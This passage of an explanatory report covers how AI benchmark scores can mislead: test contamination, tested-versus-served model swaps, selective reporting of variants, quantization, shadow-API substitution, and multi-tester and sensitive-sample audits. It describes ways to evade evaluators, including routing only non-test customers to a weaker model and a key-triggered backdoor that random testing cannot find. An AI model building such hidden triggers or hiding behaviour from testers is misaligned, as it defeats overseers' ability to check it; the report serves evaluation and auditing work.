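The withheld Tier 4 problems are also less secret than they were, because Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on them through the ChatGPT website. This sent the text of all 48 problems, but not Epoch's solutions, to OpenAI's servers.

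Keeping a test private also means fewer people can find its mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of its benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

### Accidental contamination

Most leaks of test data are accidental. People copy public test questions around the web, and the questions end up in the training data when developers train language models on web text. Researchers call this contamination. It inflates scores just as deliberate training on the test does, and *M-GATE* points out that testers can sometimes detect it but can't undo it.

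In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of its tasks in training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original bug fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI blames the fact that the tasks come from public code, which many developers train on, and doesn't allege that anyone trained on the tasks on purpose.

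Contamination matters most where the test itself is faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was not in the instructions. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes, but a model with no memory of the software's later history would have had to guess.

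Test items can leak into a model during the first stage of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of this in public base models, which have had only that stage. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking.

Researchers measure the inflation by comparing scores on a known test with scores on a fresh, private or reworded version. A 2024 comparison, cited in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), found that scores dropped by up to 13% on a non-public version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so that they referred to things indirectly. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, lost 7.0 points on average. Some of that loss may not come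 from memorization, because indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone. Rewording new questions in the same way would show how much of the loss comes from the wording.

Keeping half of a test private avoids the rewording problem, but the two halves have to be equally hard. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Nearly all models did better on the public half, which suggests that it is somewhat easier. OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on it on average, compared with 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error of such a gap is about 3 points. The paper treats the pattern as a signal for auditors and not as evidence of contamination, which seems right. In *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several mental skills, 47 model configurations did almost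 equally well on the public and private parts. The test was new, so the models had probably had little chance to train on its public questions.

Similar scores on the development and test parts of a benchmark can also mean that both parts have leaked. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined language classifiers on a benchmark with one part for tuning models and another for testing them. One model, whose documentation disclosed training on the development part, scored 100% on that part in English and 89% on the test part. Another scored 99.8% and 100%, but 52.3% in languages where it had not seen the data. Its documentation doesn't specify which parts were used in training.

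If there is no comparable test that the model hasn't seen, a tester can hide part of each question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the missing part more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated questions. They sometimes guessed it for the new questions too, perhaps because of patterns in how those were written, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question before.

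These methods can show that a model was probably trained on a test, but not whether its developer intended this. OpenAI advises benchmark makers to password-protect their files and developers to filter their training data for canary strings, which are unique markers placed in test files so that software can recognise the files. A dishonest developer can search for the same markers to find the test instead of excluding it.

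## How can the tested model differ from the one users get?

A tester with fresh, secret data who counts every answer has still measured only the model that ran during the test. Users may get another one. Model swaps take several forms, which differ mainly in their timing:

- Before release, the developer tests a specially tuned variant and then releases a different one.
- Before release, the developer tests many variants and reports only the best score.
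- After the test, the provider serves everyone a cheaper version of the model.
- After the test, the provider keeps the full model for most requests and sends the rest to a substitute.

Reporting only the best score of several variants is a swap only in a loose sense, because the developer may well release the top-scoring variant. But its score is partly luck, so the model tends to perform worse for users than it did in the test.

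### The experimental Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two open-weight language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, the public ranking run by LMArena. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

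Maverick's score put it in second place, but Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this was not the version the public could download. Meta's small print described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and promised to update its policies. According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants".

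LMArena then tested the downloadable Maverick, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models in the ranking have almost the same rating, so the difference between the two versions is smaller than a drop of 30 places suggests. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, so presentation probably accounted for part of its lead.

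Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that the released version of Maverick had not been tuned for the ranking. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top.

VentureBeat also reported a more serious allegation, made in an unverified post supposedly by a Meta researcher, that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called claims that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true", and no public evidence settles the matter.

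*You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, in The Decoder, reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, every published score could be genuine even though no single model achieved them all. For example, if one variant scored 90% on mathematics and 60% on coding, and another scored 60% on mathematics and 90% on coding, the developer could advertise 90% on both. But LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so this may not be a first-hand account.

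### Reporting the best of many variants

Suppose a developer makes $n$ variants that are all equally good, and each takes its own test with standard error $\sigma$. The scores will differ by luck, and the developer reports the highest. On average, that score exceeds the true value by

$$c_n\,\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two draws it is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$, for ten about 1.54 and for 27 about 2.0.

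| Equally good variants | Average best score on 500 items, if the true accuracy is 80% | Average gain in rating, if the standard error is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 6 |
| 5 | 82.1% | 13 |
| 10 | 82.8% | 17 |
| 27 | 83.6% | 22 |
| 100 | 84.5% | 28 |

The first few extra variants bring most of the gain. The calculation also assumes that luck affects each variant's score independently. This assumption fits Chatbot Arena, where each variant collects its own votes, better than a test where all the variants answer the same questions.

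In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this was at Chatbot Arena. In a sample of contests between January and March 2025, they found the 27 private variants from Meta already mentioned and ten from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 when a separate ranking for models that handle images is included. The researchers could not see the private variants' final scores, so they could not establish how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

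The researchers measured the effect of luck by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes in the ranking.

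LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, disputed much of this. It replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was just noise. This is correct, because a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a standard error of about 11 points. But a developer who submits a model twice and keeps the higher score benefits from this noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models probably reflects some real difference.

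The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers chose to make the simulated variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

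Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only cause. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points by chance. Larger gains require voters to actually prefer some variants to others. Arena regards finding the best variant as a benefit of the system, which is fair if the developer then releases it, but with Maverick, Meta released a different one.

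Arena also argued that the bias fades as people vote on the released model. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. If old and new votes count equally, an 11-point bias in the first 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more. A score on a fixed benchmark gets no new votes, so its bias stays until somebody repeats the test with new questions.

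Singh and colleagues also said that an unstated policy on private testing favored a few large companies. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025. Arena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place.

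Private testing also gives a developer data for tuning the next variant. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, which increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The experiment still shows that a developer can readily tune a model towards one kind of test.

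Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. A tester can also remove the effect of luck by testing the chosen variant once more on new questions and publishing only that result. This works even if the tester doesn't know how many variants there were.

### Storing the model in fewer bits

A provider can cut costs after the test by quantizing the model, without replacing it outright. Developers commonly store each parameter of a language model as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the parameters to fit in fewer bits, often eight or four. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the software chooses a step size for each small group of parameters and rounds every parameter to a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.1, the parameters 0.68, −0.33 and 0.12 become 7, −3 and 1, and the model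 then calculates with 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1.

For example, Llama 4 Scout's 109 billion parameters take up 218 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 54.5 gigabytes at four bits. Meta says the four-bit version fits on a single Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 16-bit version would need at least three. A smaller model can also answer faster, because the chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory.

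Quantization often barely changes benchmark scores. Every output depends on sums over thousands of parameters, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. An answer usually changes only if the model was already close to giving a different one, and some of those changes turn wrong answers into right ones. Suppose quantization makes 12 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right on a 500-item test. The score falls from 80% to 79.2%, well within sampling error, even though 20 answers have changed. Tests that use sensitive samples therefore check for changes in individual answers instead of in the score.

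Rounding to eight bits usually does little harm, but rounding to four or fewer can do more, and the model may get worse at tasks the benchmark doesn't cover. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues warn in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that a model quantized without disclosure could do worse on tasks that users depend on. Quantization is not dishonest in itself, and Meta openly describes Scout's. It becomes a model swap when a provider advertises the full model's score but serves the quantized version without telling anyone.

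### Diverting a share of requests

A provider can make a swap harder to notice by applying it to only some requests. If a share $s$ goes to a substitute with accuracy $b$, and the rest go to the real model with accuracy $a$, users get an average accuracy of

$$(1-s)\,a + s\,b.$$

If the tested model scores 80% and the provider diverts one request in ten to a substitute that scores 70%, the average score falls to 79%. Repeating the original 500-item test is unlikely to reveal this one-point drop, because the standard error is 1.8 points. Detecting it four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 10,000 items. If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run, the provider saves 9% of its running costs.

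The provider can also divert only some requests to the substitute, such as those sent at busy hours or those from customers who have never sent anything resembling a test. In the second case, a tester with a recognisable account would find nothing wrong, however many questions it asked.

### Resellers of leading models

The clearest evidence that models are swapped after release concerns resellers. Some companies sell unofficial access to leading models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Customers use these "shadow APIs" because the developer doesn't serve their region or charges more than they can afford.

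*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports widespread substitution among the shadow APIs it audited. The researchers compared each service's responses with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. One service sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with roughly 9 billion parameters, and another reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, which is also small and open-weight. A service sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was an obvious downgrade.

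A fingerprint is a statistical match. It can be strong evidence that a service isn't running GPT-5, but weaker evidence about which model is running instead, because the substitute may not be among the models compared. It also can't show who made the swap, because a reseller may have been deceived by another intermediary that sold it access.

These audits don't show that OpenAI or Google swapped anything. Substitution by resellers is a particular problem for academics who use shadow APIs, because they may publish findings about GPT-5 that actually describe a much smaller model. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore proposes a checklist for researchers to complete and publish before they collect data through an API.

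### Changes without deception

A model can also change for innocent reasons, and from the outside the result may look just like a swap. Chauvin and colleagues list further training, new system prompts (standing instructions that a provider adds to each conversation), differences in chips and supporting software, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. In three incidents in 2025, rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok.

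A routing error at Anthropic closely resembled the diversion of a share of requests. Users of its Claude models began complaining about inconsistent answers in August 2025, which at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed the inconsistency to three separate infrastructure bugs. One bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% at its peak on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, encountered the problem.

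The bugs went undetected for weeks, perhaps partly because too few answers were misrouted to change the average much. Even if the misrouted answers were ten percentage points less accurate, average accuracy at the peak would have fallen by only 1.6 points. Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its detailed account of the bugs makes this more credible, but a customer who sees only the answers can't distinguish a routing error from a deliberate reduction in quality.

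In 2026 Anthropic traced another round of complaints to changes in its products and not in its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before answering. It announced the change inside the product and reversed it on April 7 after complaints.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the model seem forgetful.
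- On April 16, a new system prompt told the model to keep its answers short. Wider testing later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

None of this affected the API, so a tester who used it in early April would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's users were getting worse results. A commitment to the model's parameters wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the parameters had not changed. Anthropic's staff and tests initially failed to reproduce the problems users reported.

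A model's score can change because the tester grades its answers differently. When Llama 4 came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Scout 36 points on its index of model ability. The Decoder reported that Scout rose to 43 after the company began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". An open-weight model can also perform differently depending on who hosts it. Al-Dahle blamed early complaints about Llama 4's uneven quality on hosting services whose software was not yet working properly.

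### Saying which version was tested

Since so many things can change, a score means little unless the tester identifies exactly what it tested. In its April 2025 statement on Llama 4, reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena gave the tested model's full name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and described it as customised to suit human preferences. It also announced a separate entry for the version on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Readers could then see which score belonged to the model they could download.

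For a model behind an API, Anthropic's experience suggests that the tester should also record the date, the product or API used, the reasoning setting and any system prompt. These details help a tester and an honest provider work out why two results differ, but a dishonest provider could still run something else under the same name. LMArena could get its own copy of the public Maverick, but for a closed model it has to send its questions to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that a model in the public ranking isn't guaranteed to be the one the developer sells through its API.

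## What does testing by many independent parties catch?

The proofs in *pvCNN* show that a developer ran a model correctly but not that the model is sound, so Weng and colleagues also rely on the varied data that outsiders bring in response to an open call. Judging one model on data from many independent testers, or multi-tester probing, can help in three ways:

- Testers from different places bring different conditions, so they are more likely to meet the ones in which the model fails.
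- Each tester's data make up only a small part of the total, so a developer gains less from obtaining any one set.
- Testers can compare scores. If the developer had some of the data in advance, the model may do suspiciously well on them.

Testing on varied data is useful even when the developer is honest. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) describes image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. They did almost equally well on the standard ImageNet test, but their scores on some sets of corrupted pictures varied by orders of magnitude more. A buyer who saw only the ImageNet scores couldn't have known which classifiers would cope with corrupted pictures.

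Splitting the data among testers reduces the effect of a leak on the published score. Suppose fitting a model to a tester's data raises its score on those data by 15 points. With one tester, a leak adds all 15 points to the published score, while with ten testers holding equal amounts of data, one leak adds 1.5.

### Ten testers and three leaks

Suppose ten testers bring 500 items each, and the developer has seen three of the testers' data sets. The model gets 95% of those 1,500 items right (1,425) and 80% of the other 3,500 (2,800). Its pooled score is 4,225 out of 5,000, or 84.5%.

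The combined score of 84.5% doesn't look odd on its own. Its standard error is only 0.5 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 83.5% to 85.5% and excludes the 80% that a new customer should expect. The problem is visible in the testers' separate scores. If the true accuracy is 80%, one tester's score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gap of 15 points is about eight standard errors.

The ten scores would normally differ somewhat even if the developer were honest. If the model's accuracy were 80% on everyone's data, the highest and lowest scores would be about 5.5 points apart on average, and more than 8 points apart only about one time in twenty. A developer who gained just 3 points from advance knowledge could therefore go undetected.

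A platform should publish each tester's score and number of items alongside the total. Publishing the median instead, which is 80% in this example, would protect users only while most of the test sets are secret. If the developer had seen nine of the ten sets, the median would be 95%, and the one tester who reported 80% would seem to have made a mistake. If the developer had seen all ten, comparing the testers' scores would not reveal the problem.

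### When honest testers disagree

A gap between testers' scores doesn't prove that the developer cheated. One hospital may have newer scanners than another, or one tester may have photographed cyclists in daylight and another at night. In the example, the three sets with high scores might be easier.

The three testers can tell the two explanations apart by collecting new items in the same way as the old ones and testing the model again. The model should score about 95% again if the data are easy, but its score should fall towards 80% if it had learned the old items. This works only if the developer hasn't changed the model in the meantime and the new items are comparable to the old ones.

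In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how much honest testers' results can differ. They used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to flag toxic comments. It flagged 20.8% of comments that mentioned Christians and 43.6% of those that mentioned Muslims, a gap of 22.8 percentage points. They then divided the comments among 20 simulated auditors. When the auditors had similar data, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap spanned 14 points. When the data differed greatly, the range was 181 points, and many auditors found that the model flagged comments mentioning Christians more often.

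Separate scores can't replace the total in fairness tests either. Suppose two banks test the same loan model. The first tests 90 men and 10 women, and the model approves 80% of each group. The second tests 10 men and 90 women, and the model approves 20% of each group. Neither bank finds a gap, but overall the model approved 74% of the men and 26% of the women. Biswas and colleagues therefore have auditors share their counts for each group, which anyone can add up correctly, and not just their estimates of the gap.

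### What joint testing has achieved

de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, measured what testers gain by sharing results. In their simulations, each agent had a limited number of queries and checked for bias on one attribute, such as gender or marital status. When two agents worked together, their average error fell by 17.4% to 24.6% on three data sets. Doubling a random sample reduces the error by about 29%, so the agents got most of the benefit of a sample twice the size.

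Planning the queries together worked less well as more agents joined. With five yes-or-no attributes, the agents divided the population into $2^5 = 32$ groups and sent the same number of queries about each. A group that made up 40% of the population would get only about 3% of the queries, even though it affected the average most. In the experiments, adding a fifth planning agent barely reduced the error or increased it. Agents who chose their queries separately and shared the answers afterwards kept improving. All the agents were honest, though, and worked for the same auditor.

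Medical researchers have also tested models at many sites, but to learn how well they perform on ordinary clinical data. *OpenFL*, a paper on software for training models across institutions, points out that this is often unclear even for contest winners, because contests usually take their data from a few institutions under controlled conditions. Privacy and ownership rules prevent hospitals from simply pooling their scans.

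MedPerf, an open testing framework, sends the model to the hospitals instead. According to *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, it tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents in a contest for software that outlines brain tumours in scans. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, the developer can't forge answers, leave out failures or see the scans. But the developer has to hand over a working copy of the model, which the owners of leading commercial models refuse to do. The MedPerf team also ran experiments in the cloud as a step towards testing models that are available only through an API, but the developer would again be the one running the test for those models.

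### Asking people to look for failures

Testers can also search for a model's mistakes. Weng and colleagues cite one such project, Google's CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning). According to Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, the project relied on people's intuition to find pictures that a model classifies confidently but wrongly.

Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, analysed the results of a search for wrong labels in a public collection of about nine million pictures. Ten people searched the collection using a list of 23 labels, such as "bird", "nurse" and "graduation", and found 10,668 different pairs of picture and label. Paid raters and six image classifiers that Google had developed between 2015 and 2022 then assessed whether each label fitted its picture.

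The raters reached a clear verdict, a majority of at least 66%, on 6,564 pairs. For 72.8% of these pairs, at least one of the six classifiers was wrong, and for 10.8%, all six were wrong. The most common reason for the errors was that the picture resembled the label, as when a bat looked like a bird. These results show that a small group can find thousands of failures, including hundreds that comparing the six models would have missed. They don't estimate the classifiers' ordinary error rates, because the participants were looking for mistakes.

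The project also shows the limits of using many testers. All ten participants drew on the same collection, so they couldn't find failures in conditions it didn't cover. About 22% of their valid submissions were duplicates. More than a quarter of the distinct pairs concerned birds, because participants could choose which labels to work on.

### Faults that appear once in a thousand inputs

Even honest testers with varied data will miss some rare faults. As with spot checks, if a fault appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, $m$ random inputs include at least one of these with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$.

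In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how many tests it takes to find a fault that appears in 1 of 1,000 inputs. A tester needs about 3,000 random items for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. One tester with 500 items has a 39% chance, while ten such testers together have a 99.3% chance if their items are independent.

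Testers can encounter a fault without noticing it. A model with 80% accuracy gets about 1,000 of 5,000 items wrong. The rare fault would cause about five of those errors, and nobody would notice them among the rest unless they were unusually serious or had something visible in common.

Having varied testers helps more here than having many. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, although some customers drive in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose snow appears in 1 of 1,000 pictures from most testers, but in half of those from a tester in the far north. Five pictures from the northern tester have a 97% chance of including at least one with snow, about the same as 3,500 pictures from the others. Scoring the northern tester's data separately would also show whether the model fails in snow, whereas a pooled score would dilute those failures.

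Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate a model's risk from random test items. Let $\delta$ be the share of inputs that trigger the fault in real use, and $L$ the increase in the model's error rate on those inputs. In the worst case, the average error of any estimate is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose a customer meets snow on half of all trips ($\delta = 0.5$) and the model's error rate is 80 points higher in snow ($L = 0.8$). With a 0.1% chance of snow in each test item, the limit is about 6 percentage points after 500 items and below 0.1 points after 5,000. But the limit is only a minimum, and it assumes that the tester knows how often the customer drives in snow. Srivastava leaves open how the limits change when the data come from several sources, as they do with many testers.

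A dishonest developer can also build a fault that no number of testers will find. In Srivastava's construction, each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only when the parts match under a rule that depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can produce matching pairs at will, but everyone else would have to guess. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions and on testers having no other way to compute a matching pair. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model.

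### Testers who aren't independent

Ten testers who took their pictures from the same website are not ten independent sources. If the errors in two testers' estimates have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ testers of equal size are worth only

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten testers count as 1.8. One leak from the shared source could also expose everyone's data, and their scores would then agree because all of them were too high. In *pvCNN* the pictures stay encrypted, so other people can't easily see that two testers have submitted the same ones. The platform could at least ask testers where their data came from.

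Testers' labels can also be wrong. Weng and colleagues assume that they are correct, which is optimistic even if no tester is malicious. In the Google project, the raters failed to reach a clear verdict on 38.5% of the pairs, even though at least 19 people had judged each one. Ordinary test pictures would cause less disagreement, because the project's participants had looked for difficult cases. Still, if 5% of a tester's labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will score only about 76%.

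Having several people label each picture helps less against sabotage than against carelessness. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) added dishonest labellers to six real data sets. Majority voting began to lose accuracy with very few of them present. Methods designed to detect them did much better.

### Testers who work for the developer or a rival

Weng and colleagues let testers join the platform freely, so a developer could register as several testers and submit easy pictures. Suppose ten honest testers find an accuracy of 80%, and the developer adds ten fake testers who submit the same number of pictures, all of which the model gets right. The pooled accuracy rises to 90%. A cryptographic proof would not detect this, because the model did give every answer.

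A rival could do more damage with less effort. One fake tester who mislabels every picture would give the model a score of zero and lower the pooled score from 80% to 72.7%. Publishing each tester's score separately would expose manipulation this crude. To avoid detection, a rival could mislabel only some of the pictures, and a developer could choose pictures that are only slightly too easy.

Biswas and colleagues studied what happens when auditors send invented results to make an unfair model look fair. In their main experiment, 20 honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones checked how another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, guessed people's occupations from short biographies. A model passed if the estimated gap between men and women was no more than 5 percentage points. The true gaps were 27.2, 14.8 and 6.3 points in three cases. The table shows the share of audits that the unfair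 model passed.

| How the auditors combined their results | Gap of 27.2 points | Gap of 14.8 points | Gap of 6.3 points | All audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding all the counts | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Median | 5% | 46% | 20% | 24% |
| Average without the most extreme values | 0% | 71% | 53% | 41% |
| AUDITOPUS, the researchers' method | 0% | 0% | 9% | 3% |

When the auditors added up the counts, one dishonest auditor was enough to make the model with the smallest gap pass every time. Ignoring unusual results can guard against this, but it also discards honest results from auditors with unusual data. Even when every auditor was honest, taking the median let the model with the 14.8-point gap pass in 15% of runs.

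AUDITOPUS compares each auditor's results with that auditor's own earlier ones. The audit takes place in rounds, and an honest auditor draws questions at random from a fixed set, so its results should stay fairly steady. The attacker in the experiment keeps changing its invented figures to cancel out the honest ones. If a new report differs from its sender's history by $S$ standard deviations, it gets a weight of

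$$\frac{1}{(1+S)^2}.$$

A report two standard deviations from the sender's past results counts one ninth as much as a report that matches them exactly.

This is a good defence against an attacker who keeps adjusting its figures, but one who sends identical false figures every round might get around it. Under the same formula, such an auditor arouses almost no suspicion and would usually get more weight than an honest auditor, whose figures vary by chance. Biswas and colleagues argue that a steady attacker gives up the ability to respond to honest reports. But an attacker who works with the developer may already know roughly how large the true gap is, and can choose suitable figures in advance.

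The method also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that somebody approves every auditor beforehand, which rules out fake identities. MedPerf similarly requires administrative approval for each benchmark, according to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026). An open marketplace would have to give up some openness to do the same. The marketplace could also have a referee inspect a random sample of each tester's pictures and labels, which would catch careless labelling and obviously easy pictures.

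### A swap that treats every tester alike

Suppose all ten testers are honest and independent and nobody has leaked any data. The developer runs a larger model for all of them, with a true accuracy of 90%, and later sells the one that scores 80%. The testers' scores will mostly fall between 87% and 93%. No tester stands out, because the swap raised everybody's expected score by the same amount. The pooled score has a standard error of 0.4 points, but it measures the larger model's accuracy, so adding testers makes that estimate more precise without revealing the swap.

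Comparing testers' results can expose a swap only if it affects some testers more than others. If the developer changed models halfway through, the early scores would differ from the later ones. Testers could also send 500 new items each through ordinary customer accounts after the model goes on sale. With 5,000 items in each round, a fall in the overall score from 90% to 80% would be unmistakable.

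Even this check would miss a smaller change. The quantized model in the earlier example lost 0.8 points of accuracy, which is about one standard error of the difference between two rounds of 5,000 items. The testers would need roughly 40,000 new items in each round to detect a loss of that size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

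## How do sensitive samples reveal a changed model, and who must hold the original?

The testers in the last example compared only scores, so they needed about 40,000 new items in each round to notice that quantization had lowered a model's accuracy by 0.8 points. But the quantization changed 4% of the model's answers, so a tester who knew the original model's answer to every item would have a 95% chance of finding a changed one within 74 items.

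A sensitive sample is an input built so that even a small change to the model changes its answer. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) presents the method for a company that owns an image classifier and pays a cloud provider to run it. The provider might compress the model to save money, or an intruder might tamper with it on the way to the cloud or in storage. The company can't check by asking for the model's hash or downloading the model again, because a dishonest provider can keep the original file, use it to answer either request, and run a different model.

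The company can check the cloud's model because it still has its own copy. Before the upload, it uses this copy to make a few sensitive samples and work out the right answer to each. Later it sends the samples to the cloud as if they were ordinary requests. If even one answer differs, the cloud is running a different model.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $w$, and takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 as input. It multiplies the two and answers "yes" if the result is at least 1, and "no" otherwise. The original has $w = 2.00$, but the provider runs a copy with $w = 1.95$.

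| Input | Original output | Changed output | Movement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.9$ | 1.800 | 1.755 | 0.045 | "Yes" both times |
| $x = 0.505$ | 1.010 | 0.985 | 0.025 | Changes from "yes" to "no" |

The output moves further at $x = 0.9$, but it starts so far above 1 that the answer stays the same. At $x = 0.505$ the original only just reaches "yes", so a smaller movement is enough to change the answer. A tester who sees only the answers should therefore look for inputs close to the boundary between two answers.

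The answer changes only for inputs from 0.5 to about 0.513, which is 1.3% of the range. A tester picking inputs at random would need about 230 for a 95% chance of including one of these. The owner, who knows that $w$ should be 2, can choose 0.505 straight away.

A sample can still miss a small change. At $x = 0.505$, the answer stays "yes" until $w$ falls below 1.980, so this sample would miss a change to 1.99, although $x = 0.501$ would catch it. Some changes escape every sample. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), whose *TamperNN* describes a similar method, point out that a tester who sees only labels can distinguish two models only if the models label at least one input differently.

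### How VerIDeep measures sensitivity

A real classifier has millions of parameters, and the owner doesn't know which of them somebody will change. Write $W$ for the parameters the owner wants to protect, $\Delta w$ for the change in them, and $f_i(W, x)$ for the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for a picture $x$. For a small change, a first-order expansion gives

$$f_i(W+\Delta w,\, x) \approx f_i(W, x) + \left(\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right)^{T}\Delta w.$$

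The gradient, $\partial f_i/\partial W$, lists how fast the probability changes with each parameter. Multiplying each rate by the change in its parameter and adding the results approximates the change in the probability. The approximation ignores terms that depend on the square of the change, so it works best for slight tampering.

Since the owner can't know $\Delta w$ in advance, He and colleagues work with the size of the gradient alone. They define the sensitivity of the output as

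$$S(x) = \sum_i \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert^2.$$

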